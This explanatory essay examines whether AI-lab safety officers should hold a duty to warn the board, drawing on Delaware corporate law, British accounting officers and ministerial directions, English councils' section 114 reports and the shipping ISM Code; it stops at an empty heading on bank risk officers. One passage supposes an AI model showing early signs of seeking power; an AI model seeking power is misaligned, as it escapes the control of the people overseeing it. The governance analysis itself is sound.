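# The duty of safety officers in AI labs to warn the board

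## The officer, the board and the duty to warn

Some organisations have a designated officer, a named person whose duties, under law or company policy, include warning the governing body of risky decisions. The governing body is the group with final authority over the organisation, usually the board of directors or a committee that the board has empowered. In British public bodies, the designated officer is the accounting officer, the senior official who answers personally for the use of public money. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to create comparable posts. Anthropic, for example, has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the company's policy on severe risks from its models.

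The safety officer's core duty is to warn the governing body about risks, but this duty alone gives the officer no power to stop anything. How much a warning achieves depends on who holds power in the company and what they would have known without the warning.

### Who decides, and what they know

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, the board either manages the business or directs the people who do. In practice, boards direct by setting strategy, overseeing risk, and choosing the chief executive, who runs the company day to day through senior officers for areas such as finance, research and legal affairs.

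Delaware's general company law largely leaves it to a company's bylaws or board to settle which officers there are, what they do, who picks them and how long they serve. The law does not require a safety officer, but a board is free to create the post, choose the holder itself and fix the term. A board may also give most of its powers to a committee, provided that all the committee's members are directors. A safety committee of employees, however senior, is therefore not a board committee. It has only the authority that the board or the chief executive delegates to it, and they can withdraw that authority.

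Most directors are not executives and do the job part-time, so most of what they know about the company comes from its executives. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, treats this as a principal–agent problem. The board (the principal) is legally responsible for overseeing risk, while the executives (the agents) do the risky work, know far more about it, and may tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

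Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on officers' reports. A warning presumably weakens that protection, since a director who has read that a test went badly cannot so easily claim to have trusted a favorable summary of the same test. The directors may still go ahead, even knowing what the officer knew. The State of Delaware, in *The Delaware Way*, describes a policy of deference to the business judgment of directors who act loyally and carefully.

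Officers already have some general duty to pass bad news upward. The main authority is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), in which stockholders sued the company's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, over a culture of sexual harassment. The court held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. They must make a good-faith effort to set up ways of learning about trouble, and must deal with warning signs in their own area or report them upward. According to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the court reasoned partly that officers run the daily business and so are best placed to see such signs, and that the board relies on them for timely information. According to *Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight*, a note by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, a chief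 executive or chief compliance officer has duties across the whole company, while most other officers have narrower ones.

This is a weak basis for a safety officer's duty. An officer is liable only for acting in bad faith, such as by consciously ignoring the signs, and not for carelessness. The claim against Fairhurst later failed on procedural grounds. The stockholders had not asked the board to bring it, and under the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* it could survive only if they showed that asking would have been futile. The case also concerned misconduct. An officer's duty to the board is much less clear when the company is about to do something dangerous but legal, which is the usual situation with a new AI model, so a company that wants such warnings has to put the duty in writing.

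### Where the officer sits

The standard way to divide these jobs comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body. *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (IIA, 2020) sorts the work of handling risk into three "lines". The first line is the people who make and sell the product, and who therefore take the risk and have to manage it. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, takes these people in an AI company to be research leads, product managers and the executives above them. The second line supports, monitors and challenges the first, and is usually made up of risk, legal and compliance teams. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

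In the three lines of defence model, a designated safety officer normally belongs to the second line, which monitors risk management. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, three-quarters of respondents said that their organisation followed the model. Schuett looked for good studies of whether it reduces risk and found none, only some evidence that internal audit on its own does some good.

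### Five things an officer may hold

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the textbook process for a release. The company compares its test results with limits it set beforehand. If the risk is over the limit, the company adds safeguards and reassesses the risk. If the risk is acceptable, it may release. Somebody has to declare the risk acceptable, and the safety officer's role in that declaration can vary widely.

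Suppose a lab plans to release a model on Friday. On Wednesday the safety officer learns that the model did worryingly well on one test of its ability to break into computer networks, and that the team has not finished a second test. The chief executive wants to keep the release date.

| The officer holds | What happens | Who answers for what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A duty to warn | The officer tells the governing body about the bad result and the unfinished test. The release goes ahead unless someone with authority stops it. | The chief executive answers for the release, and so do directors who knew and allowed it. The officer answers for the warning: whether it was prompt, accurate and complete. |
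| A right of access to the board | The officer can ring a director on Wednesday night without asking the chief executive. | The chief executive still answers for the release. The directors have a direct source, and find it harder to say that nobody told them. |
| A power to delay | The officer holds the release for a week while the team finishes the test. | The officer answers for the lost week. Whoever decides at the end of it answers for the release. |
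| A power to veto | The model stays unreleased until the officer agrees, or until the board overrules the officer if the rules let it. | The officer shares responsibility for any release that the officer approves. |
| Ownership of the risk decision | The officer weighs the danger against the benefit of releasing on Friday, and decides. | The officer answers for the outcome. |

A company can give a safety officer a duty to warn the board, access to the board, or both. An officer with the duty but no access has to send the warning through the people whose plan the officer is criticising, and they may soften or delay it. An officer with access but no duty can stay silent without breaking any rule, which is the easy choice when everyone is tired and the launch event is already scheduled.

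The officer needs less evidence to delay a release than to veto it. An unfinished second test is enough to justify holding the release for a week, but nobody knows on Wednesday whether the model is too dangerous, which is what the officer would have to claim to block it indefinitely.

The stronger powers also have drawbacks. Once a release needs the officer's consent, other managers may treat that consent as settling the matter and stop looking for problems themselves. Schuett, citing Davies and Zhivitskaya, repeats a common complaint about layered oversight: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The problem is greater if the officer owns the decision, because the officer then has to consider revenue and competitors as well as danger, and nobody else in management has the job of telling the board that the decision looks wrong. The IIA avoids this by leaving responsibility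 for a risk with the managers who run the product, even where the risk officer reports straight to the board.

### Whistleblowers, auditors and outside evaluators

A designated officer differs from a whistleblower, who acts by choice and often goes outside the usual channels, to a regulator or a journalist. Schuett imagines an engineer who comes to believe that a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer may keep quiet out of loyalty or fear, which in most jobs would break no rule, but a designated officer who did the same would be failing at the job. The duty can also leave the officer with less legal protection, because some whistleblower statutes do not cover "duty speech", the warnings that an employee gives as part of the job.

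An internal auditor also reports to the board. In Schuett's account, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust the risk officer's figures. In the Friday case, the safety officer would report that the model did worryingly well on the network test, and the auditor would report, probably some months later, that the lab keeps running such tests too late to act on the results. Auditors protect their independence by staying out of management's decisions, and the IIA has them decline to vouch for any activity they are responsible for or recently were. An officer who can veto releases therefore cannot also audit the company's release process.

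Outside evaluators have the great advantage of having no career inside the lab to protect. One example is METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do on their own and has examined models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. But outsiders also have the drawbacks that Schuett lists for external audits: they may lack context, companies may not want to show them sensitive work, and an audit usually captures a single moment. An evaluator may therefore not know about an incident that happens after the test.

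### The officer's difficulty

The designated officer works inside the company and knows about Wednesday. But colleagues there also control the officer's career, and they may not want the board to hear what the officer must tell it. The chief executive who chose the Friday date may also write the officer's appraisal, set the bonus, approve the team's budget and decide who gets promoted. The officer will be aware of this even if nobody makes a threat.

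A safety officer's oversight can suffer for reasons other than money and promotion. Schuett collects criticisms of the three lines of defence model that apply directly to the role. Monitors who work close to profit-seekers can come to share their attitude to risk. They often lack the expertise to challenge the people they watch, and they may not realise that they see only what those people choose to show them. An officer who embarrasses a research team in front of the board also still needs that team's data afterwards.

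In the McDonald's case, stockholders alleged that the human resources department ignored complaints about co-workers and executives, that employees feared retaliation for complaining, and that Fairhurst, whom the stockholders also accused of harassing employees, never told the directors about the problem. The court had to accept those allegations as true at that stage, and nobody proved them at trial. If they were true, having an officer responsible for hearing about such problems did not help the company.

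A better reporting line can reduce the difficulty. The reporting line is who appoints, instructs, appraises, pays and can dismiss the officer. The IIA wants the governing body to hire and fire the head of internal audit, and to meet them without managers present. A board could treat a safety officer the same way, and some regulated financial institutions must by law give their risk officers a similar reporting line. The IIA nevertheless holds that people in monitoring roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice is part of how management decides. That seems right, and it also has a benefit, because an officer entirely outside management would probably be left out of the meetings where managers make decisions.

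### Why AI labs raise it sharply

Short release schedules leave little time for any of this. Each round of added safeguards and new tests takes days, and a part-time board may have no meeting scheduled between a bad result and the launch. Schuett points out that researchers and engineers often evaluate their own models during development, have strong incentives to deploy quickly, and may play down a worrying result without meaning to. A late warning can also be worthless, because a lab cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once it has published them.

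Few directors can judge the evidence themselves. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable models. Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards or a halt. They apply these thresholds differently and often leave no margin for error in the tests. There is also no agreed way to combine different kinds of risk, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model. When the safety officer and the chief scientist disagree about the network test, a director may have to rely mostly on which of them seems more credible. Other checks on the company may not help much. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), independent assurance of these developers still covers mostly narrow technical questions.

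If criminals use the model to break into hospital networks, the patients bear much of the harm, but they have no vote at the lab. According to the State of Delaware, directors owe their duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, although some AI labs have written a wider public purpose into their charters. A board could therefore act lawfully and still accept a risk that the patients would refuse. Outsiders often cannot see the decision. Labs tend to run their most advanced systems internally before anyone else has access, and Ziosi and colleagues report that far less is known about how companies decide on that internal use than about their public releases.

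## How the British accounting officer warns and is overruled

In British central government, an official who thinks a minister is about to misuse public money must object in writing. The minister can still go ahead, but only by giving a written direction, a signed order to proceed despite the objection. The official then sends the objection and the direction to people outside the department who can ask questions about them.

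The rules are in HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* (2025), the handbook for central government spending. The April 2026 update (HM Treasury, 2026) added guidance on unusual and contentious spending, according to govukdiff (2026), a site that logs changes to government web pages. The Treasury's change note lists no changes to the chapter on accounting officers.

### The officer and the four tests

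Every department, agency and other central government body must have an accounting officer, usually its most senior official. In a department this is the permanent secretary, the civil servant who runs it under the minister. The Treasury appoints the departments' accounting officers, who normally appoint those of the smaller public bodies their departments sponsor.

The accounting officer is therefore unlike the safety officer in the Friday example, who watches over other people's work. The accounting officer runs the organisation and would have to carry out the decision they think is wrong.

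The officer answers personally to Parliament for how the organisation uses its money. The officer signs the accounts, approves major projects, and appears before the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine past spending. There the officer must take responsibility for all the organisation's business, including what a subordinate handled or what happened under a predecessor. The committee can also ask to hear from the predecessor.

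The officer has to check spending against four tests. Suppose a minister wants to spend £40 million on a new ferry service to an island, starting this summer.

- Regularity asks whether the spending is within the rules. The department needs a legal power to pay for ferries, money that Parliament has voted, and the Treasury's consent.
- Propriety asks whether the proposal meets high standards of public conduct and respects Parliament's expectations. Picking the ferry operator as a favour to a friend would fail.
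- Value for money compares the proposal with the alternatives, including doing nothing. The officer has to judge this for the public finances as a whole, so it is no defence that another department will bear the extra cost.
- Feasibility asks whether the department can do it properly and on time with what it has. The ferry fails if no suitable ship is available before winter.

In applying all four tests, an accounting officer must take the minister's aim as given. The officer may object that the ferry is a poor way to serve the island, but may not object to the aim of serving it. Similarly, the National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, may not question the merits of a policy's objectives in its value-for-money reports.

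The tests leave a lot to the officer's own judgment. The Treasury's "acid test" is whether the officer could defend the spending if asked. HM Treasury's *Spending in a Crisis* repeats this test for emergencies, when the officer may have very little evidence and only a few hours.

### From assessment to direction

Accounting officers must routinely check significant proposals against the four standards. For the government's largest projects, they must do this in a written assessment when they approve the outline business case, an early statement of costs and benefits. They must write another if the project later departs from the standards or from the plan they approved. The finance director signs off the draft before the officer does, and the department publishes a summary. A written assessment is also good practice for other spending that is both novel and contentious.

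If the ferry fails a test, the officer first looks for a change that would let it pass, such as leasing a smaller ship or starting next spring. Much of the work probably happens at this stage, in private. Civil Service World, a trade publication, quotes Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government think tank, describing "a long period of vigorous argument" between the permanent secretary and the minister. The minister has to take the argument seriously because the Ministerial Code requires ministers to heed their accounting officers on the proper conduct of public business.

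If the minister still wants the ferry as planned, the officer must ask for a written direction. The request has no set form, but it has to identify each test that the proposal fails. Accounting officers usually talk to the Treasury first. Unusual spending often needs the Treasury's consent, but that consent does not replace the direction. An oral direction needs prompt confirmation in writing.

The officer should have the minister's written instructions before going ahead. So besides the duty to warn, the officer has a small power to delay until the minister signs.

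Once the minister has signed, the officer must carry out the direction "without further ado". The officer must also promptly send the request, the direction and any other relevant papers to four readers:

- the Public Accounts Committee;
- the select committee of MPs that covers the department;
- the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office;
- the Treasury Officer of Accounts, whose team at the Treasury deals with accounting officers.

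The officer then publishes the request and the direction on the government's website, unless the public interest requires confidentiality. Publication has been the default since 2011, according to *Ministerial Directions*, the government's collection of these documents. Scotland has a similar procedure. Under the Scottish Government's *Memorandum to Accountable Officers*, publication should usually follow within a month, and the direction must also appear in that year's accounts.

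Confidentiality is sometimes reasonable. *Directions overview*, a guide to the practice, gives the example of a bailout. If the government announces that it is rescuing a company and that its officials think the rescue is poor value, the company's creditors may demand their money at once and ruin it. Even then, the papers go to the same outside readers. The Treasury says in a written answer, republished by the parliamentary tracking site Parallel Parliament, that the officer must also tell the chairs of the two committees why the matter is confidential and when that is likely to end.

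An officer who has not asked for a direction can still alert Parliament. If the ferry only just passes the tests and the risks remain high, the officer may publish a summary of the assessment or write to the Public Accounts Committee.

### What responsibility moves

The Institute for Government says the accounting officer implements the decision, "but the minister bears responsibility for it". Riddell describes this arrangement as protection for the official in front of a select committee. If MPs ask why the department paid too much for a ferry, the officer can explain the minister's reasons, and the MPs can read that the officer advised against it.

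The minister takes responsibility only for the choice to go ahead. A direction does not make unlawful spending lawful, and a court can still strike it down. Irregular or improper spending remains so after the minister signs. The department must disclose it in the annual accounts, and if the amount is large enough, the auditors may qualify their opinion on those accounts.

The officer also remains responsible for running the ferry, and must still check the operator's invoices even after being directed to accept a high price. The Treasury expects the officer to bring the scheme back within the tests as soon as possible, and to ask the minister at suitable points whether the direction still stands. If the scheme changes, for example if its cost rises from £40 million to £60 million, the officer has to consider whether it needs a new direction.

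The officer is presumably still accountable for the warning itself, because a minister can hardly take responsibility for a problem that the officer left out of the letter.

### The academy trust, a version with a board

Unlike a minister, who can sign an order alone, a company's board is a group of people with legal duties of their own. In public bodies with an independent board, such as charities and companies, the accounting officer is normally a board member. Under Treasury rules, if a proposal would put the officer's personal duties in conflict with the duties of a board member, the officer must vote against it and may not simply abstain. If the board is considering something that falls short of the Treasury's standards, the officer follows a procedure that the body has agreed with its sponsoring department.

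Academy trusts have a detailed version of this. An academy trust is a charitable company that runs state-funded schools in England, and its trustees are also its company directors. Its funding agreement with the government obliges it to follow the Department for Education's handbook.

The Department for Education's *Academy trust handbook 2025* requires a trust's board to appoint an accounting officer, who should be the chief executive, or the principal if the trust has only one school. The officer must advise the board in writing if it is considering something incompatible with the trust's articles (its constitution), the funding agreement or the handbook. The officer must also do this if the board fails to do something the funding agreement or handbook requires. If the board is inclined to carry on anyway, the officer must consider its reasons. An officer who still believes there is a breach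 must immediately notify the department's own accounting officer in writing.

Suppose a board wants to hire the chair's brother to repair a school roof without getting other quotes. On Monday the chief executive writes to the board that this breaks the handbook's rules. On Thursday the board replies that the brother is cheap and can start at once. The chief executive considers the reply, decides that the hire would still break the rules despite the low price, and writes to the department that day.

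A trust's board never signs a direction, so there is no signature to transfer responsibility from the accounting officer to the trustees. The officer must also take the matter further. A permanent secretary who receives a direction carries it out and sends copies to the outsiders, but a trust's accounting officer tells the department while the board is still planning to act, when there may be time to stop it.

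A new edition of the handbook took effect on 1 October 2026, according to the Department for Education's *Letter to accounting officers* (2026). The duty to warn seems unchanged. *Role of the accounting officer* (2026), guidance issued that July by the trusts' membership body, the Confederation of School Trusts, describes it in almost identical terms. According to the law firm Ward Hadaway's summary, *What's new in the Academy Trust Handbook 2026*, the new edition also requires the accounting officer to notify the board when the trust may be unable to keep operating financially. The trustees must then act, which includes telling the department.

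The department can act on a warning by intervening when a trust breaks the handbook and by recovering money where it finds irregularity or fraud. *Part 6*, the intervention chapter of an older edition, allows it to investigate a trust and see its books. The department can also discover problems that nobody reported. The Department for Education's *Academies accounts direction 2025 to 2026* requires the accounting officer to make a yearly statement on regularity, propriety and compliance, and an independent accountant to give a separate conclusion on regularity. An officer who kept quiet about the roof would still have to sign that statement, and the accountant might find the problem.

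The main weakness of this arrangement as a model for AI labs is that the accounting officer is the chief executive. The rule protects the government from a reckless board, but the plan in front of a board is often the chief executive's own. In the Friday example, the chief executive wanted to keep the release date. The Confederation of School Trusts tells accounting officers to take particular care over executive pay and deals with connected people, which helps only if the officer is honest about them. English councils give a comparable duty to their chief finance officer, who is usually not the chief executive.

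### How often ministers overrule their officials

Directions were once rare. The Institute for Government counted 55 between 1990 and early 2015, about two a year, and only five of those came after the 2010 general election. They have since become more common. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* gives seven for 2018, five for 2019 and 19 for 2020. *Directions overview* puts the 2020 figure at 20 and reports no more than nine in any other year from 1990 to 2022.

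The Covid-19 pandemic caused most of the jump. In June 2020 the government published six directions from Alok Sharma, the business secretary, overriding officials' doubts that business support schemes would be value for money. Other directions allowed the health and welfare departments to exceed their spending limits. Many of these directions probably did not reflect a disagreement between minister and official. Nobody could show within a few weeks that emergency support was good value, and an official may well have thought that the evidence was inadequate but that the government had to pay anyway.

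The counts are therefore a poor measure of conflict and also incomplete. Before April 2011 there was no general requirement to publish directions, and even now the government does not publish information about confidential ones. In an answer of 2 March 2026, the Treasury would not say whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Powers*, 2026).

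### Pergau, Kids Company and Rwanda

The best-known direction concerned a hydroelectric dam at Pergau in Malaysia. In 1991 Tim Lankester, permanent secretary of the Overseas Development Administration, objected to spending £234 million of British aid on it. His economists thought Malaysia could get the electricity much more cheaply from gas. But Margaret Thatcher, as prime minister, had already offered Malaysia help, and Britain was selling the country arms. Douglas Hurd, the foreign secretary, directed Lankester to pay.

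The National Audit Office reported on the dam in 1993, and the Public Accounts Committee questioned Lankester. The World Development Movement, a campaign group, then took the government to court. In November 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful, because the law allowed such aid only to promote development and the dam was too uneconomic to qualify. The government kept its promise to Malaysia with money from outside the aid budget.

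Kids Company was a London charity for vulnerable children that had received more than £40 million from central government. In June 2015 it needed another £3 million to restructure. Richard Heaton, permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office, advised that the grant would not be value for money, but two ministers, Oliver Letwin and Matthew Hancock, directed him to pay it. The charity received the money on 30 July and closed on 5 August.

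It is not clear that this fully vindicates Heaton, because in 2021 a High Court judge found that the restructuring would probably have succeeded without unfounded allegations of abuse at the charity. A warning can be reasonable when given, whatever happens afterwards, so counting the disasters that follow is a poor way to judge the officers who give warnings.

In April 2022 the government announced a plan to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, starting with a payment of £120 million. Matthew Rycroft, permanent secretary of the Home Office, accepted that the scheme was regular, proper and feasible. He objected on value for money because he lacked enough evidence that it would deter people from crossing the Channel in small boats, though he did not claim that it would fail to. Priti Patel, the home secretary, directed him to go ahead.

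The Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful in November 2023, and a new government cancelled it in July 2024. The new home secretary put the total cost at £700 million. Four people had gone to Rwanda, all voluntarily.

In all three cases the official objected on value for money and the minister paid anyway. But these cases are famous because they went badly. Far fewer people have heard of any warnings that persuaded a minister to drop a bad idea.

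### Whether the threat matters more than the direction

Defenders of the system say that it works mostly because the prospect of having to give a direction deters ministers. Durrant, in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, says that ministers who hear that a policy may be poor value or hard to carry out "will normally decide to pursue other options". A minister who overrules the accounting officer has to sign a document that the opposition and the newspapers will read, alongside a letter from the department's most senior official explaining what is wrong with the plan. Ministers know, even before the official mentions a direction, that most plans are not worth that exposure.

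The public record cannot show how often warnings work, because a successful warning leads to no published direction and often leaves no other public trace. Two directions a year is consistent with ministers nearly always backing down, but also with officials nearly always avoiding asking for a direction.

There is good reason to think that officials sometimes avoid asking for a direction. A permanent secretary has to keep working with the minister afterwards, and may want another senior job. In 2016 the National Audit Office warned that accounting officers had weaker incentives to protect value for money than to satisfy their ministers. The Kids Company case fits this pattern. Officials had worried about the charity's finances for more than a decade, while the government kept funding it, before Heaton asked for a direction.

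The pandemic also suggests, though less strongly, that embarrassment normally keeps down the number of requests for ministerial directions. Requests rose sharply when a direction no longer implied that the minister had done anything foolish. But emergency spending was also much harder to justify than ordinary spending, so the number would have risen anyway.

Both claims are probably true. The threat of a request for a direction depends on officials resisting the temptation to keep quiet, because a minister has no reason to fear a request that the permanent secretary will never make. An occasional direction, even one that changes nothing, shows other ministers that their own officials might ask for one too.

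If an accounting officer decides that a proposal fails a test and the minister still insists on it, the Treasury's rule is that the officer "shall" ask for a direction. Because the rule leaves no choice, a permanent secretary can tell an angry minister that the request is not a personal attack, and that the Public Accounts Committee would want to know why the officer had not asked. This is much easier than defending the request as a personal choice. The rule does not help if the officer never writes down that the proposal fails the test, which is presumably how most officers avoid asking.

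### Someone outside who reads the letter

This procedure depends on other people seeing the letter after the minister signs it, because a minister would risk very little by giving a direction that was simply filed away.

The Comptroller and Auditor General has a right to see, at all reasonable times, any documents an examination reasonably requires, not just those the accounting officer chose to enclose. The National Audit Office tries to agree the facts with the department before it reports, so that MPs can spend the hearing on the decision rather than on what happened. The Public Accounts Committee then questions the accounting officer, usually in public. MPs can also question the minister, in the departmental select committee or in the House of Commons. The official and the minister therefore have to answer to MPs, who work for neither of them, for the warning and the decision to ignore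 it.

The government also has to reply to the committee's reports. According to *Public spending*, a government guide to the system, it does so in a document called a Treasury Minute, and departments report twice a year on how far they have carried out the committee's recommendations. The Treasury says the first reply generally takes about two months and must give reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

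A private AI lab has nobody in this position unless a law or the company's own rules create one. Its board can usefully question both the safety officer and the chief executive. But if the board itself decides to release the model, the same directors receive the warning, reject it and keep the only copies. Even if the lab adopted the two letters word for word, the person overruling the safety officer would still risk almost nothing by signing.

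If a warning about a dangerous model contains secrets, as labs might argue, the lab has reason to choose its reader carefully. In Britain, even the government's confidential directions reach the auditor and the committees. The reader need not be Parliament. As academy trusts show, it can be a government department that automatically receives the letter, can see the accounts, and has some power over the organisation.

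An outside reader for an AI lab would also have to act faster than the British ones. The National Audit Office reported on Pergau about two years after Hurd signed, and the court ruled a year after that. Even that late, the court could make the government find the money elsewhere, but a lab that has published a model's weights cannot get them back.

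## Other offices with a duty to warn, compared

Outsiders who read a British accounting officer's letter may take years to judge it. Other offices with a duty to warn work to deadlines of 21 days or even one business day, and in English councils the warning itself stops the spending. Similar duties exist in shipping companies and European banks, and for the lawyers and auditors of companies listed in the United States, but their force varies widely.

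### English councils, where the warning stops the spending

An English council has a chief finance officer and a monitoring officer, who watches for breaches of the law and is often the council's senior lawyer. Both officers must warn the elected councillors in writing.

Under section 114 of the *Local Government Finance Act 1988*, the finance officer must report if the council is about to spend money unlawfully, is taking an unlawful course of action that is likely to cause a loss, or is about to make an unlawful entry in its accounts. The officer must also report if the year's spending is likely to exceed the money available, including borrowed money. Newspapers call these reports "section 114 notices", but Turner points out in *No such thing as a s114 notice* that the term is not in the Act.

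The procedure runs as follows.

1. Before reporting unlawful conduct, the finance officer consults the chief executive and the monitoring officer as far as practicable. Neither can veto the report.
2. The officer sends the report to the council's auditor and to every councillor.
3. A pause begins that day. If the report is about unlawful conduct, the council must stop that conduct. If it is about overspending, the council may not enter any new agreement that involves spending unless the finance officer authorises it in writing, with reasons.
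4. The full council must meet within 21 days to decide whether it agrees with the report and what to do. It cannot leave this to a committee.
5. The pause lasts until the end of the first business day after the council has finished considering the report, whatever the council decided.

If a council misses the 21-day deadline, the pause continues until it meets, so nobody can end the pause by putting off the meeting. If the council pays for the unlawful conduct during the pause, the law treats the payment as beyond its powers, even if a contract required it.

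In most councils a small executive, or cabinet, takes the main decisions. When the executive itself acts unlawfully, the finance officer reports to it instead, though every councillor still gets a copy. Under section 115B of the Act, the executive must then write down what it will do and why, and send this to the auditor, the councillors and the finance officer.

The monitoring officer has a similar duty under sections 5 and 5A of the *Local Government and Housing Act 1989*. The officer must report any proposal, decision or omission that breaks the law or is likely to. Section 5A, which covers the executive, has the same 21-day limit and a similar suspension. It also requires the same written reasons, but not a copy for the auditor.

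The freeze on new agreements originally had no exceptions, which could have stopped a council from signing a deal that would save it money. Under the *Local Government Act 2003*, the finance officer can now allow an agreement that is likely to improve the situation, keep it from getting worse or stop it from happening again.

### Birmingham in September 2023

Birmingham City Council had already paid more than £1 billion to settle claims that it paid women less than men for comparable work. In June 2023 officials told the cabinet that new claims might cost another £650 million to £760 million. To stop the bill growing, the council had to regrade its jobs under a fair pay system by April 2025.

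In July 2023 Birmingham City Council imposed spending limits like those of a section 114 freeze, but without a section 114 report. On 1 September its external auditor wrote that earlier accounts might have badly understated the equal pay bill. Four days later the interim finance director, Greenway, told every councillor that the council could not meet its costs (*Report to all Elected Members of Birmingham City Council*, 2023). New commitments then needed her agreement, and employees who ignored the controls faced disciplinary action. The full council met on 25 September and accepted her view. It planned an emergency budget for the following month, according to BBC News' *'Bankrupt' Birmingham City Council approves finance plan*.

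The council still had to choose how to regrade its jobs. On 1 September a committee had picked an option that depended on three trade unions signing an agreement by 9 a.m. on 11 September. Two refused and the third did not reply. On 15 September the council leader agreed to call the committee again to approve the remaining option, hiring an outside firm. On 19 September the government announced that it might send in commissioners to help run the council, and the next day the leader asked that the committee not meet.

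On 21 September, the monitoring officer, Berry, warned in her *Report to all Elected Members of Birmingham City Council* (2023) that the failure to decide was itself likely to break the law. Greenway's second *Report to all Elected Members of Birmingham City Council* (2023), issued the same day, treated the growing bill as unlawful spending. Both officers put the cost of delay at £5 million to £14 million a month.

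The leader then told the auditor, Grant Thornton, that the committee could not decide because of the officers' reports. Grant Thornton's *Birmingham City Council External Audit 2020-21 to 2023-24* did not settle whether he was right, but it found that the council could have debated the new reports on 25 September and chosen an option at the same meeting. Some officers had thought this left councillors too little time to prepare. On 28 September the council still had no option in place.

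A pause works well against a harmful action, but it does little about a harmful failure to act and may even provide an excuse for it. An AI lab could have the same problem with a model already in use. If the safety officer warns that nobody has switched off a dangerous feature, a pause would leave it on.

The people who gave the warnings also remained under pressure. Grant Thornton reported that some senior politicians had asked for an investigation into Berry's legal advice, although several senior barristers supported the advice in their opinions. Some politicians also wanted the council to investigate officers for taking notes of meetings and giving records to the auditor. The leader and his deputy complained that Berry's advice had gone beyond legal matters and was not always balanced. Leading councillors told the auditor that they had confidence in senior management, but some officers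 feared for their future at the council.

The £760 million estimate behind the first report turned out to be much too high. In 2023 the auditor thought the final bill might exceed £1 billion, but by the following spring Fortune (2024) was reporting a new estimate of about £250 million. Max Caller, the lead commissioner, called the £760 million "probably a worst-case position", because the council had calculated it before negotiating with the unions was a prospect. In BBC News' *Birmingham equal pay bill could be less than £760m*, he described it as a maximum the council carried for accounting purposes. The council and the unions have since settled, according to BBC News' *City's equal pay dispute with female staff settled*.

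Greenway was probably still right to report. That year's budget also had an £87 million gap, and she could not put a smaller bill in the accounts just because the claims might settle for less. But the measures that followed were hard to reverse. The Audit Reform Lab's *Briefing note on Birmingham City Council budget 2025/26*, by academics critical of the commissioners, objects that the commissioners continued with £750 million of asset sales after the claims had settled for reportedly about £250 million. So a warning based on a worst case should include a date for checking the estimate again.

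### Why finance officers hold back

Parliament gave finance officers this power because many were no longer part of senior management. Harbord recalls in *The responsibilities of the section 151 officer* that he and the others who worked on the draft wanted the full council to hear the officer's view before it decided. They expected officers to use the power rarely, against particular projects.

Finance officers issued section 114 reports even less often than councils threatened to. Harbord writes in *Without a 'generous' settlement the risk of section 114s looms large* that officers thought issuing one was "very poor form and could be career limiting". He recalls Liverpool's finance officer telling him that the council leader had banned his report from the councillors' mail, so the officer delivered it to each of them by bicycle. Central government has since asked councils to alert it before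 they issue a report, so that it can offer help and avoid the publicity.

Some of this reluctance is reasonable. Langley argues in *If we have to issue a s114 notice 'we have failed'* that with support there is always another option, and that control should stay with the councillors. She came close to issuing a report only once, when she was new to a council and found it was heading for reserves of minus £4 million. Chapman, a former leader of Nottingham City Council, says in *Section 114* that the reports badly damage a council's reputation, partly because people wrongly take them to mean bankruptcy. The law firm DWF says some commercial contracts now let the other party pull out once a council's finance officer has issued a report.

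These views come from people who worked in or for councils, and they do not separate the effect of the spending freeze from that of the headlines. Reports may also have been rare because few councils were breaking the law or running out of money. Still, an officer will want to be very sure before sending a warning that they know will stop new spending, alarm suppliers and perhaps end a career.

### The person ashore

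Shipping went almost to the opposite extreme. On 6 March 1987 the British car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The official inquiry, led by Mr Justice Sheen, found that captains in the fleet had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and that managers ashore had dismissed the request. The people at sea knew about the danger, but nobody in the office was responsible for reporting it to top management.

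The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the International Safety Management (ISM) Code in 1993, and it became compulsory for passenger ships in 1998. Clause 4 requires every ship operator to designate at least one person ashore with direct access to the highest level of management. This person monitors each ship's safety and makes sure it gets enough resources and support from shore.

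Suppose a ferry's door sensor keeps failing. The crew report it under the safety procedures the Code requires, and the company must investigate and correct the fault. If the fleet manager keeps postponing the repair, the designated person can take the matter directly to the chief executive. The Code sets no deadline for doing so and does not require a written warning or a reply from the chief executive.

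The designated person also has no power under the Code to hold the ship in port. The captain does, because the Code gives captains overriding authority over safety on board. Separating the duty to warn from the power to stop the ship lets the person ashore report a doubtful sensor without cancelling the voyage. But this arrangement depends on a captain who is willing to upset the company, and an AI lab has no obvious equivalent of the captain unless it gives someone on the release team the same authority.

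Government inspectors, or organisations acting for them, check the operator's safety system every year, but they do not automatically get a copy of each warning. An operator could therefore pass its inspection because it has good procedures, even if its chief executive was ignoring a particular problem.

### The bank's head of risk

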